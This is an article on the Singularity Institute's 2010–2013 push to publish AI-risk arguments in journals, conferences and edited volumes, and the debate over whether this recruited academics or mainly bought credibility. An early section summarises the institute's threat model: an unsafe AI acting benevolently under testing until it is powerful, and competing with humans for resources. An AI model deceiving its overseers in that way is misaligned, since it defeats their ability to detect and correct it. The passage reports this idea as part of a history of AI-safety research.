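# The Singularity Institute's academic outreach through papers and edited volumes, 2010–2013

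## The Singularity Institute and the academic world around 2010

The Singularity Institute was a small American nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). For most of its first ten years, its staff published on the institute's own website. Between 2010 and 2013, they and their associates tried to publish the same ideas in philosophy journals, conference proceedings and academic books. People in and around the institute disagreed about the effort's purpose and results, including whether the papers drew academics into the subject or mainly made the institute look credible to donors, recruits and other outsiders.

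The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) listed published research first among its priorities for 2011–2012, because it would advance the mission directly and "improve the credibility of our organization", which would help with raising money and attracting talented researchers. Holden Karnofsky (2011) of the charity evaluator GiveWell recorded similar aims in notes from an interview with staff that February. Two staff members, Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman, were trying to place the group's ideas wherever academics might publish them, to improve "our prestige and engagement with the broader intellectual community". These stated aims don't establish which effect was larger, since one paper could serve both purposes and its effects depended on who read it and what they did afterwards.

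### The institute and its argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher without a university post, founded the institute in 2000 with two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to Timelines' online *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, they declared on their tax forms that its purpose was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". By 2010 the declared purpose was to research safe AI and foster a community of researchers who would work on it. Building that community required professors, whom the institute had little need of when it planned to create the AI by itself.

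The institute moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005, and the investor Peter Thiel soon became its best-known donor. The institute started the Singularity Summit, an annual conference for a general audience, in 2006. In 2009 Yudkowsky opened LessWrong, a forum on rationality that became the institute's main source of recruits. In the institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the staff announced that they had sold the Summit to Singularity University, a separate organisation, and would change the institute's name to avoid confusion. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013, and its older web pages now carry that name too.

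Michael Vassar, who had a business degree and came from a music licensing company, became president in February 2009. In *Introducing Myself* (2009), a post on the institute's blog, he promised more research and more publication, citing as an example two chapters that Yudkowsky had written for an Oxford University Press book. Salamon and Shulman then did much of the academic writing. Yudkowsky, who was the source of many of its ideas, was working on two books about rationality in early 2011. Luke Muehlhauser, who had left a job in information technology, arrived as an intern in April 2011 and was executive director by November. Louie Helm, hired that summer as director of development, raised money and also wrote a paper with Muehlhauser. Staff told Karnofsky that the institute spent about $500,000 a year, and that $250,000 of the previous year's income had come from Thiel.

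The institute, now called MIRI, gave a short version of its argument in 2010 in the document now on its website as *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. It begins with the statistician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines able to improve their own intelligence would set off an "intelligence explosion" and far surpass human abilities. In the institute's view, such machines could be dangerous without hating people, because most would pursue some goal, and the energy and materials humans need to survive are useful for almost any goal. Testing might not reveal the danger, because an unsafe AI would have reason to act benevolently until it was powerful. The change might also come quickly, because there could be enough hardware to run many fast copies of the right software by the time anyone wrote it.

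The institute's remedy was Friendly AI, meaning AI with benevolent motives that stay stable while the system rewrites itself. Its proponents thought that most goals would be stable, much as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill. They thought it would be harder to choose the right goals in the first place. Human values are too complicated to write down as a fixed list, so the AI would probably have to learn them from people.

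Late in 2010 a specialist who knew the institute well could still complain that nobody had set this case out properly. Ben Goertzel designs systems meant to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), that is, abilities as broad as a human's. He had held the title of director of research at the institute while it helped to fund his OpenCog project. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, reported having at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the topic. He had found no clear logical argument that building AGI without something like a proof of its safety would very probably end the human race. So he assembled one from what he had heard and read:

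1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are fragile as well as complex, so a rough copy of them in a machine would soon drift into something with little respect for the original.
3. An AGI that reaches a certain level is fairly likely to improve itself so fast that people could not stop it.
4. Such a jump would probably end in disaster unless the designers had made the system provably Friendly beforehand.

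Goertzel found the first premise reasonably plausible but was much more doubtful about the other three, for which he had seen no careful arguments. Part of his complaint was that readers had to piece the case together from blog posts, conversations and web essays. The institute itself described its 2010 statement as a "whirlwind introduction". Journal referees would have insisted on seeing the premises in one place, with a defence of each.

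### Journals, conferences, books and web pages

Whether the institute already had an academic record in 2010 depends on what one counts. A journal article is submitted as a complete manuscript to an editor, who normally sends it to two or three specialists for peer review. They can recommend rejection, and they usually ask for changes even when they like the paper. This takes months and often more than a year. In philosophy, journal articles count more towards a career than any other short publication, and readers can still find them later through libraries and citation indexes.

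Conference papers vary more in how strictly they are reviewed. The leading computer science conferences review full papers about as strictly as journals do and reject most of them. At smaller interdisciplinary meetings, the organisers often choose speakers from abstracts and later print the finished papers with little further checking. The 2010 European Conference on Computing and Philosophy chose speakers from abstracts. In *Singularity Call For Papers*, Shulman passed its invitation on to LessWrong readers, with extended abstracts due on 7 May for a meeting in October.

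The academics who edit a volume invite authors or issue an open call for chapters. They may review the chapters themselves or send them to outside reviewers. A chapter's prestige comes largely from the publisher and the editors, so one in an Oxford University Press book looks good on a list of publications even if few people buy the book.

Nobody has to approve a web document. Its author can post it the same day, correct it later and distribute it for free. Working papers, technical reports and preprints (papers that authors put online before formal publication) look like academic articles but don't need outside approval either. Academics do read such documents, but a busy academic has less reason to spend an afternoon on a long web essay by a stranger, and many prefer to cite work that other specialists have checked.

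### The record up to 2011

In 2012 the institute counted five peer-reviewed publications by its research fellows and associates for the whole period from 2000 to 2011:

- Yudkowsky, "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", a chapter in *Artificial General Intelligence* (Springer, 2007)
- Yudkowsky, "Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgement of Global Risks", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008)
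- Yudkowsky, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in the same Oxford book
- Yudkowsky, "Complex Value Systems Are Required to Realize Valuable Futures", in the proceedings of AGI-11, the 2011 conference on AGI
- Daniel Dewey, a research associate, "Learning What to Value", in the same proceedings

Yet early in 2011 Muehlhauser wrote, in *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals*, that the institute had "no publications in established peer-reviewed journals". Both statements are true, because three of the five works are book chapters and two are conference papers. The conference papers also came after Muehlhauser's post, since AGI-11 met in August. When he wrote it, the institute was in its eleventh year and its peer-reviewed output was three chapters, all by one person.

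Those chapters had been slow to appear. Yudkowsky announced a draft of "Levels of Organization" in April 2002, five years before Springer printed it, and wrote the two Oxford chapters in 2005, three years before their publication. In an early attempt at journal publication, the institute paid for two papers intended for a special issue of the philosophy journal *Minds and Machines*, but the issue fell through and the papers were left without a venue.

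The count left out most of what the institute's people wrote. MIRI now lists 23 articles dated from 2001 to 2011: the five above, nine papers from conferences on computing and philosophy, seven working papers and two preprints. The institute did not explain why it left out the nine conference papers, but the most likely reason is that the conferences selected papers by abstract. The count also left out most of the six "foundational publications" named in the institute's strategic plan. One of these was Yudkowsky's 2004 essay on coherent extrapolated volition (the proposal that an AI should pursue what people would want if they knew more and thought better). Only one of the six, the Oxford chapter on AI as a factor in global risk, had been peer reviewed.

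Some academics knew of Yudkowsky's work despite his thin record in journals. The third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard university textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, mentioned Friendly AI and cited Yudkowsky. It came out in December 2009, before the publishing effort began, so the later papers do not account for all of the academic interest.

### The academics within reach

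Researchers in several small fields were already working on related questions, most obviously in machine ethics, the study of how to make machines act ethically. A list of target journals in the comments under Muehlhauser's post gives *Minds and Machines*, *Ethics and Information Technology* and *AI & Society* as the field's usual outlets. It includes Michael and Susan Anderson, Colin Allen, Wendell Wallach and Yudkowsky among the leading researchers. By 2011 the field also had substantial books, including *Machine Ethics* from Cambridge University Press and *Robot Ethics* from MIT Press. Louie Helm (2011), in a year-end appeal to donors, welcomed these books but objected that such projects dealt with limited applications and left out AI smarter than people. Helm had a fundraiser's reason to stress this difference, but it was real, since much of machine ethics concerned systems that engineers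 could build soon, such as military robots.

AGI researchers shared the institute's belief that machines with general intelligence were possible, and they had held their own conferences since 2008. They mostly published designs and theories. The programme of AGI-10, in March 2010, opened with tutorials by Marcus Hutter on a mathematical theory of universal AI and by Goertzel on using virtual agents and robots in research. But the previous year's *Conference Schedule*, for AGI-09, included a full day on the social and economic effects of success in building AGI. The proceedings of the 2008 conference included Steve Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives", which the institute cited for its claim that AIs would compete with people for resources.

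These academics' work was the closest in subject to the institute's, and they had the most to lose if it was right. Goertzel pointed out that anyone who fully accepted its central claim would have to stop building AGI and stop publishing on how to build it. After he described his own project on his blog that autumn, readers influenced by the institute filled the comments with hopes that it would fail.

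Philosophers and computer scientists who met at the conferences on computing and philosophy had no such stake. Shulman and others from the institute spoke at their European and Asia-Pacific meetings in 2009. Amnon Eden, a computer scientist at the University of Essex who later co-edited the Springer volume *Singularity Hypotheses*, organised a track on the technological singularity for the 2010 meeting in Munich. "Technological singularity" is a looser term that can mean an intelligence explosion or radical change through accelerating technology. Shulman urged LessWrong readers to submit papers and said the institute might pay travel costs for selected ones. Shulman again wanted both respectability and colleagues, writing that good papers "can help to legitimate and cultivate the field", while poor ones could do the reverse.

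The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Nick Bostrom's research group at Oxford University, was the Singularity Institute's closest ally. Bostrom had co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, and in 2008 he and Anders Sandberg wrote a long technical report on whole brain emulation, the idea of running a copy of a human brain on a computer. In January 2011 FHI held a conference in Oxford, which its *Winter Intelligence Conference 2011* page described as "bridging philosophy, cognitive science, and machine intelligence". Shulman wrote papers with Sandberg, Bostrom and their colleague Stuart Armstrong. He also gave a seminar in Oxford on how evolutionary pressures might shape the values of AI. The Oxford Martin School's notice for it, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, described him as "an independent scholar supported by" the Singularity Institute's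 Canadian arm.

The alliance gave the institute's writers co-authors with university affiliations. It also makes the early publications weaker evidence of wider academic interest. Goertzel co-edited the 2007 Springer book and Bostrom co-edited the 2008 Oxford book, so all three of Yudkowsky's chapters had editors close to the institute.

### Main publications, 2010–2013

The dates follow MIRI's list where the institute's own people were the authors.

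- 2010: the philosopher David Chalmers publishes "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*.
- October 2010: staff and associates contribute five papers to the Munich conference, among them Joshua Fox and Shulman's "Superintelligence Does Not Imply Benevolence".
- August 2011: Yudkowsky and Dewey present their papers on value at AGI-11.
- 2012: the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* prints replies to Chalmers. The LessWrong post *Journal of Consciousness Studies issue on the Singularity* lists Hutter, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber among the contributors. A later issue adds Shulman and Bostrom's "How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?".
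- 2012: Kaj Sotala publishes "Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds" in the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness*.
- April 2013: Springer publishes *Singularity Hypotheses*. MIRI counts 20 chapters, four of them by its researchers and associates, including Muehlhauser and Salamon's "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" and Muehlhauser and Helm's "Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics".
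- 2013: Roman Yampolskiy and Fox publish "Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence" in the philosophy journal *Topoi*.
- 2013: the institute issues two long technical reports, Yudkowsky's "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" and Sotala and Yampolskiy's "Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk: A Survey". The survey later appears in the journal *Physica Scripta*.
- 2014: two pieces from the same effort come out late, Bostrom and Yudkowsky's "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" in a Cambridge handbook and Muehlhauser and Bostrom's "Why We Need Friendly AI" in the journal *Think*.

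## The case that papers would bring academics in

Carl Shulman's invitation to the 2010 Munich conference contains a short version of this case. Shulman expected good papers to build up the field and thereby "reduce existential risk", the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, but didn't explain the many steps between a conference paper and a lower risk. The argument works if the problem needed many more people than the institute had, and if most of those people worked in universities.

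MIRI's fundraising appeal *Announcing the 2010 Singularity Research Challenge* (2009) lists decision theory, computer science, cognitive and moral psychology, and technology forecasting among the fields that work on Friendly AI had to draw on. But the institute had only a handful of researchers and, as far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody whose main training was in philosophy.

Shulman's warning that poor papers could do harm was part of the same argument. An academic who first meets a subject through a weak paper may never look at it again. Shulman therefore offered to discuss ideas and drafts with anyone who had doubts about them before submitting. Two years later, a critic was blunter in the comments on *Raising safety-consciousness among AGI researchers*, a 2012 post by Muehlhauser. The critic wrote that an AI researcher who caught the institute using advanced concepts it understood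 poorly would take its staff for cranks, even if their conclusion was true.

### Five reasons to publish in journals

Muehlhauser made a fuller case in *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals*, in March 2011, before he joined the institute. By his own estimate, he had read about 80% of the literature on machine ethics, and he concluded that on the most important issues the field was still behind where Yudkowsky had been in about 2001. Muehlhauser already agreed with Yudkowsky, and he conceded in a footnote that the field had made valuable contributions. But he put part of the blame on the institute, which had never explained its ideas in the academics' language or in their journals. If that was why they were behind, the institute could help them catch up by doing so.

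He gave five reasons for publishing, two of which concerned reputation. Many donors knew the difference between a conference paper and a journal article and would think more highly of an institute that published in journals. Publishing would also make its views look "less cult-like". The institute could gain both benefits even if no academic read beyond the title. The other three reasons depended on researchers reading the papers and acting on them.

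One argument for papers was that they would give the institute a shared language with academics. People kept asking the institute why it couldn't simply program an AI to maximise human happiness. To understand the answer, they had to read dozens of interdependent blog posts with unfamiliar vocabulary. A short article with proper citations could answer the question once, in terms researchers already knew.

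Muehlhauser also expected papers to bring help with the problem itself. His example was Gert-Jan Lokhorst, a Dutch philosopher interested in machine ethics. Muehlhauser suspected that Lokhorst hadn't read Yudkowsky, either because he had never heard of him or because he couldn't risk spending time on work that no journal had reviewed. The papers were meant for capable people who were already interested in the subject but whom a web forum wouldn't reach.

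The last reason was to get criticism, which Muehlhauser added after a commenter argued that it should be the main purpose of any publication. The month before, Holden Karnofsky had told the institute's staff in an interview that he had seen few knockdown answers to their arguments, but that this might be because the people best placed to answer were "more or less ignoring you". If so, the lack of answers did little to support the arguments.

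### Six steps to a journal article

Muehlhauser admitted that he had never published in a philosophy journal and was passing on the advice of people who had. The easiest route, he wrote, was to be a respected academic at a major university, or to find a co-author who was. His advice for everyone else had six steps:

1. Write in the style of English-language philosophy, which newcomers can really learn only by reading hundreds of articles.
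2. Use the field's existing terms and categories. An author who wants a new term should first explain the idea in the old ones and then argue for the change.
3. Put the paper in context, with a short overview of the field, the answers other people have given and the reasons for wanting another. Cite the literature throughout.
4. Send a good third draft to the philosophers whose work it discusses most. They will probably read it, because philosophers get much less attention than scientists, and will probably send comments within a month or two.
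5. Begin with established but less prestigious journals, and move up as the publications accumulate. For work like CEV, the major journals included *Minds and Machines* and *IEEE Intelligent Systems*.
6. Know your strengths and weaknesses. Someone with brilliant ideas but no patience for research should team up with someone who enjoys it.

The fourth step was itself outreach, because the most relevant specialists would see the argument before any referee did. Even a paper that every journal rejected might reach a few of the right readers. The second and third steps required the most change from the institute, because its writers had spent ten years developing their own vocabulary. Muehlhauser illustrated this change by imagining that it was 2004 again and that he and Yudkowsky were writing the essay on CEV for a journal.

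### Rewriting coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) begins with a choice between two boxes, A and B, one of which contains a diamond. You choose box A because you guess the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky used "volition" for the sense in which you wanted box B even though you chose box A.

He then gave the choice to a man called Fred, who asks a helper for box A. If the helper knows the diamond is in box B and hands over box A anyway, Fred gets what he asked for and is no better off. As Yudkowsky described it, Fred will be disappointed when he opens the box and will predictably wish he had chosen the other. He wanted "the box containing the diamond", and would have asked for box B if he had known the facts. A powerful AI could make the same mistake on a much larger scale if it carried out people's literal requests, so Yudkowsky wanted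 it to act on humanity's volition, as far as people's volitions agreed.

Muehlhauser thought a journal would object to the new word, because philosophers already had a large and precise literature on "informed desires", or what a person would want if fully informed. They would say that Fred desires the diamond as an end and box A only as a means to it, and is wrong about which means will work. A journal article should choose one version of this vocabulary and cite the people who use it. Muehlhauser would also have replaced some of the essay's smaller coinages. He preferred "uncertainty" to Yudkowsky's "spread" for cases where nobody could predict what a person would turn out to want. Yudkowsky's "muddle", which philosophers would call inconsistency, covered people who wouldn't want a banana if they got one but would complain if they didn't.

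The more serious problem was the word "extrapolation", which Muehlhauser thought Yudkowsky had used for two different things. In the diamond case, extrapolating Fred's volition means replacing his false belief about the boxes with a true one. He wants the diamond both before and after. But Yudkowsky's formula for CEV also includes what we would want if we "were more the people we wished we were, had grown up farther together", and growing up with other people can change what a person wants for its own sake.

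In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred has decided to kill a man called Steve. He says it is because Steve hurts people, but this is a rationalisation of his hatred for Steve. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If the AI works out what Fred would think if he felt less hatred, it finds that he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky left the killing out of Fred's volition. Here the AI has to consult a Fred with different feelings, whereas in the diamond case it only had to consult a Fred who knew what was in the boxes.

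Philosophers have good reason to keep these two operations apart. If an AI corrects only Fred's beliefs, his own ends still determine whether it has helped him. If it also changes his ends, somebody has to decide which changes count as growth and which as damage, because different experiences would produce a different Fred. An objection to changing his ends may therefore not apply to correcting his beliefs.

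Muehlhauser's criticism was fair, but Yudkowsky had not entirely overlooked the difference. He measured extrapolations by "distance". A short one leads to a conclusion that Fred would accept as soon as someone explained it, while a medium one leads to a conclusion that would be obvious to him only after a long education. The diamond was a short-distance case and the killing a medium-distance one. This makes the difference one of degree, and Yudkowsky suspected that people who routinely modified their own minds would see Fred's change of heart as a short step too. A philosophical referee would probably have wanted an argument at that point. Muehlhauser later reported in the comments that Yudkowsky agreed that the distinction was useful, and had left it out because the essay didn't go far enough into the problems of implementing CEV.

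Once somebody had translated Yudkowsky's theory into philosophers' terms, decades of earlier work became relevant. One commenter searched for those terms and found that some of their own objections to the theory were already standard. Muehlhauser and Helm later recommended "ideal preference theories", the philosophers' name for this family of views, in their chapter on machine ethics. The forum user crazy88 and a co-author took the comparison further in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013), tracing the idea back through Peter Railton and John Rawls to Henry Sidgwick in 1874.

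Their article showed that "informed desire" had troubles of its own. Someone who wants to see a film has good reason to look up when it starts. A fully informed version of the same person already knows and has no desire to look it up. Several philosophers had therefore changed the question from what your ideal self would want to what your ideal self would advise you to want. The philosopher David Sobel had raised four objections to these "ideal advisor" theories in 1994, and the article tried each of them on CEV:

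- Your ideal self today and your ideal self next year may give different advice, and it isn't clear which one to follow.
- A person may have to live some lives in order to judge them, and living one can spoil their judgement of the next. They could live each life with amnesia about the others and recover all the memories at the end, but the person who remembered everything might still judge the separate lives badly.
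- The same process might drive the person insane.
- A perfected self might look down on the ordinary one and conclude that it would be better off dead.

"Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV" suggested that CEV could escape the first three of Sobel's objections if many simulated versions of a person voted and traded with one another in a kind of parliament. The fourth objection still seemed to apply. The paper also pointed out that CEV was a way for a machine to find out what people value, so it could tolerate some errors that would ruin a definition of value. Sobel had written his objections ten years before Yudkowsky's essay, apparently without AI in mind, but they could still show where the proposal was weak. Muehlhauser had hoped to get this kind of help from a shared language.

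Yudkowsky commented that major philosophers were apparently reading the article, which he welcomed, but he worried about what they might miss. He wrote that a philosophy student might advise a chess programmer to make the program play "good moves", and define those as wise and well-informed ones, but the programmer needs a test for winning positions that a computer can run. Yudkowsky liked the ideal advisor theories because they sounded like something a machine could compute, or at least approximate, by giving a model of a person's decision-making better information and letting it run for longer. An author writing for philosophers therefore had to explain this engineering requirement as well as use their terms.

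If philosophers did read the article, that supports only part of Muehlhauser's case. The citable version appeared on MIRI's own website, so language familiar to them would have attracted them without a journal's approval.

### From a paper to a recruit

Supporters of publication also argued that papers would bring in new colleagues. Busy academics, they said, read peer-reviewed work and cite it in their own, which passes the idea on to others, some of whom take up the problem themselves. Each of these steps could fail independently. Nobody set out the argument in full, so it has to be pieced together from Muehlhauser's post, the comments on it and a second LessWrong discussion in June 2012.

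One of the first commenters in 2011 doubted that academics needed journals to find the institute, because *Time* magazine had mentioned its plan to build Friendly AI and a curious machine ethicist could look up the rest. Muehlhauser replied that academics have more to read than they have time for, so reading only peer-reviewed work is a useful filter. He added that even someone curious enough to open the 2004 essay might give up after a few pages of strange terms and no answers to the standard objections. He had tried several times to read it himself and got confused.

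In the second discussion, *academic papers are a terrible way to discuss Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser added that famous scientists receive a few supposed unifications of quantum theory and relativity every month, and can save time by checking whether the author bothered with peer review. The sceptic who had started the discussion thought that most people who cited the lack of peer review had some other reason for ignoring the institute, and would ignore a reviewed paper too. Sending the same text to two similar groups of academics, as a web document to one and with a journal's name on it to the other, could settle the matter. The sceptic would be right if both groups ignored it equally.

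One reader in the discussion said that Nick Bostrom's papers had drawn them further into the subject, partly because of peer review but mostly because the papers were "clear, rigorous and self-contained". This is one person's memory of events long past, and it suggests that a well-written web document might have had most of the same effect. Muehlhauser had a partial answer, which was that writing papers forced him to write clearly and connect each claim to earlier research. Referees had also improved his two chapters for *Singularity Hypotheses*, although he found some of their comments useless. Peer review could therefore attract readers by improving the writing, even if they never checked where it had appeared.

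A commenter supposed that academics writing for journals would rather cite another journal article than a paper on a website, and might be more willing to read the website copy if a published version existed. This fitted the institute's practice of posting its papers online for free, where Muehlhauser believed far more people read them than in the journals. If the commenter was right, a paper that had been online for years should attract noticeably more academic citations after a journal printed it. Frequent citations of web-only works such as the 2004 essay would count against the claim.

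Another commenter thought that an idea's authors would have to promote it only until it entered the academic literature, because the difficult part "only has to be done once" and academics could then learn about it from one another. The best evidence of this would be papers by people who had never dealt with the institute, citing others who hadn't either. If most papers on the subject still had an author or editor from the institute's circle several years later, the idea had not begun to spread by itself. The later papers would also have to get the argument right, since a garbled version can spread just as easily.

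Even a widely read paper might bring in no new researchers. Muehlhauser said that several important people had come to the subject through Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's papers, but he named only Nick Beckstead and Jason Matheny because he didn't have permission to name the others. When the sceptic pressed him for evidence, he only asked whether the claim was really so hard to believe. His own career modestly supported it. He had thought the singularity "kinda silly" until he came across the arguments of Good, Yudkowsky and Chalmers, then left his job to work on Friendly AI. But he wasn't an academic, and he didn't say that peer review had influenced him.

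Confirming this step would require academics who could say which paper they read first and whose own work changed soon afterwards. The timing matters because academics who arrived after Elon Musk's 2015 donation to the Future of Life Institute, a separate nonprofit, may have come for grant money. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* describes how Musk gave the institute $10 million and it then invited researchers to apply for $6 million of that. GiveWell called these the first grants explicitly meant to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety.

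AGI researchers, who had the most to lose if the argument was right, were harder to win over than philosophers. Yudkowsky cared more about reaching them and objected in 2011 that philosophers were not the real audience. Muehlhauser answered that AGI researchers also read *Minds and Machines* and *IEEE Intelligent Systems*. In *Raising safety-consciousness among AGI researchers*, he proposed combining personal conversations with papers on the basics of the problem. He wanted to focus on very able people whose work was close to AGI, such as the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and the neuroscientist Henry Markram.

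The institute was also studying scientists who had changed course because they feared the consequences of their research, such as Joseph Rotblat, who left the Manhattan Project before the end of the war. By that standard, outreach could succeed even if no one cited the papers, as long as an AGI researcher read one and then dropped a dangerous project or began to work on safety.

A commenter on the 2011 post suggested recruiting academics more directly, by writing papers with them. The institute would gain the academic's skills and bring a new person into the field, while the academic would gain a publication. The commenter advised choosing a topic, style and journal to suit the academic's discipline, because a paper outside it might do less for their career. This is perhaps the most believable part of the case, since a co-author has to spend months with the argument and defend it to referees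 under their own name, while a reader may give the paper only an hour. Even *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*, a follow-up post in April 2011, recommended working with established academics, as Shulman was already doing, and said the institute could "greatly influence" them.

Shulman's main collaborators are poor evidence that papers brought academics in, because AI risk was already part of their job at FHI. Better evidence would be an academic who had never written about AI risk before working with someone from the institute, and who later published on it again without them.

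## The case that papers earned credibility

The other main reason for publishing was to gain credibility, which required much less from readers. A donor may think better of an organisation just from seeing a journal's name on its website. If this was the papers' main benefit, they could have been worth writing even if they recruited no professors, as long as the better reputation brought in money or staff, or got the institute a hearing it wouldn't otherwise have had.

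### Publication in the 2011 plan

In their August 2011 strategic plan, Singularity Institute staff divided the organisation's work into three strategies: to solve open research problems in Friendly AI, to "mobilize additional human capital and other resources", and to run the organisation better. They put "public-facing academic deliverables" under the second, alongside the Summit, LessWrong, videos and grant applications. In their near-term priorities, however, they gave direct progress on the mission as a reason to publish, along with credibility that would help them raise money and attract recruits. How much of each they expected from a typical paper is unclear from the plan.

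They were more specific about what they would do with extra money. If annual fundraising grew by $500,000, they would hire two more full-time researchers and run a summer programme for students who had done well in mathematics and computing olympiads. They would also offer prizes for solving important problems and let tenured professors apply to spend sabbaticals at the institute. The sabbatical plan did depend on credibility, because professors have an obvious reason to look at a host's academic record.

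But the plan set no target for the number of papers and included no way to tell whether the institute's reputation was improving. In the same list of priorities, staff called the rationality community, most of which they had reached through LessWrong, "a critical source of funding and talent". Papers were supposed to bring in new sources of support, since most existing supporters had not come through papers.

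### Five purposes for a paper

In the LessWrong discussion of June 2012, the sceptic who had started it asked Muehlhauser what the institute's papers were for. He gave five purposes:

1. Interest capable people whom cheaper methods wouldn't reach, including busy ones who use peer review to decide what to read.
2. Save time on conversations. Staff couldn't talk to every interested person, and blog posts were often too disorganised and ambiguous to take the place of a talk.
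3. Gain some prestige and credibility, because these mattered to many of the people the institute cared about.
4. Show that the institute could do serious research.
5. Push its writers into being clearer and connecting their arguments to the research literature.

The third and fourth purposes are about reputation, and the first partly depends on it. The list doesn't include original research. Muehlhauser noticed this later in the exchange and declined to add it, though he said papers sometimes produced some. He wrote that almost all research on Friendly AI happened outside papers. Less than a year earlier, the strategic plan had given direct progress on the mission as the first reason to publish.

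The fourth purpose was to show that the institute could do research, which its own secrecy had made hard to demonstrate. Yudkowsky had spent a year on Friendly AI research with a colleague, Marcello Herreshoff, and the institute had little to show outsiders for it. As Muehlhauser put it, "Eliezer did some work with Marcello that we can never tell you about" didn't convince most people that the institute could do research. Shulman had explained the previous November that Yudkowsky was reluctant to release work he thought relevant to building AGI. The institute was therefore least willing to publish the technical results most likely to impress AI researchers. It could safely publish philosophy and forecasting, but these impressed those researchers less.

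The sceptic also doubted that the institute could gain much prestige, because academic prestige comes mainly from posts at elite universities, which most of its people lacked. Muehlhauser replied that he didn't care about "average prestige in academia". He wanted certain people to find the institute credible enough to read and engage with, and he thought many of them would check for clear writing and references before they checked the author's employer. His example was a chapter he had written with Helm, then called "The Singularity and Machine Ethics". He wrote that it looked "much less crankish" than Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* of 2001, even though neither he nor Helm had an elite affiliation.

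### How a paper works as a signal

Economists call an act a signal if it shows observers something about a person because other kinds of people would find it harder or more expensive to do. Posting a long essay on a website is a poor signal of seriousness, since a crank can do it just as easily. To publish in a journal, an author normally has to read what others have written, cite it fairly and satisfy independent referees. This is tiresome for a serious group but very hard for someone who thinks the existing literature is worthless. A reader can also check the result in a minute by looking up the journal.

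Suppose 100 unknown groups send their work to a famous scientist, and five of them deserve a reading. Three of those five have passed peer review, and so have three of the other 95. If the scientist reads only the reviewed work, half of it will be worth the time, compared with one in 20 if he or she reads everything. The scientist misses two good groups but avoids 94 readings. Now suppose undemanding venues have published 30 of the other 95, instead of three. Then only one in 11 of the published groups is worth reading, and the filter hardly helps.

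A publication therefore proves more when it was harder to get. The institute's early record was weak in this respect, because editors close to the institute had accepted the chapters and conferences had chosen many of the papers from abstracts. Weak articles in a journal issue could also make a good one less credible. Muehlhauser said that if a journal wanted 30 hours of revisions that didn't improve a paper, the institute wouldn't bother publishing there. That made sense for people whose careers didn't depend on a particular journal, but if authors can always move on to an easier one, readers who know the journals will learn less from a paper's publication.

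The signal also works only on people who use it. Readers who judge the arguments directly learn little from a journal's name, as do those who look for a university post or a working product. Readers who think the author is mainly trying to impress may even be put off. One such reader, commenting on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute critique*, a LessWrong post that reprinted part of Karnofsky's assessment, felt that the institute's "academic outreach" often seemed more concerned with manipulating opinion, and wrote that its people "smell totally unlike scientists and quite like philosophers". Another commenter in the thread, however, gave two reasons why the institute didn't look worth investing in: its publication record and money that had gone missing. At least some potential donors did look at the papers, and in 2012 the record could still count against the institute.

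A commenter on Karnofsky's full post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, most clearly separated the papers' credibility from their content. The commenter found the papers "fluffy" because they argued for points that seemed obvious, such as that human-level AI was likely before 2100, and had tended to regard them as outreach. But the commenter also saw "gigantic benefits" in having people at the institute whose publications let others treat them as experts, because journalists and conference organisers call on experts for interviews and panels. On this view, the institute should support publication regardless of the research's value. This account of how the media choose guests is plausible, but the commenter gave no example of a paper leading to an invitation.

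### What GiveWell and Jaan Tallinn relied on

Karnofsky left the fullest record of an outsider deciding how much the institute's publications should count. In his first opinion, published in June 2010, he said that the risks of AI deserved serious discussion but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors (GiveWell 2010). When he interviewed its staff the following February, he told them that he agreed with many of their most controversial views, including that unfriendly AI was an existential risk. He doubted whether they were the right team to do anything about it.

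Since he knew little about AI research, he looked for what he called "impressive" achievements, meaning things that many people have tried to do and few have managed. He mentioned patents, publications and commercially viable innovations. He didn't think the mission required any of them, but he thought a team with rare insight should be able to turn that insight into something outsiders could recognise. He also expected that trying to do so would hold the staff accountable to "something other than your own intuitions".

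The staff said that publishing in traditional academic journals was one of the challenges they had set themselves. They were also looking for more prestigious affiliations, and Vassar wanted to assemble a panel of recognised experts to make sense of the research on subjects such as nutrition. The staff were less sure about patents and products, because knowledge that helped people build AGI could also help someone build a dangerous AGI.

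Karnofsky's reasoning was close to the signalling argument, and he included publications among the things he wanted to see. But he said the institute's existing publications were in philosophy, "which is of questionable relevance in my view". He wanted to know whether the staff could solve problems in AI, and a philosophy journal's approval was evidence only that they could do philosophy. He suggested that the institute develop something harmless and useful, such as speech recognition or translation software.

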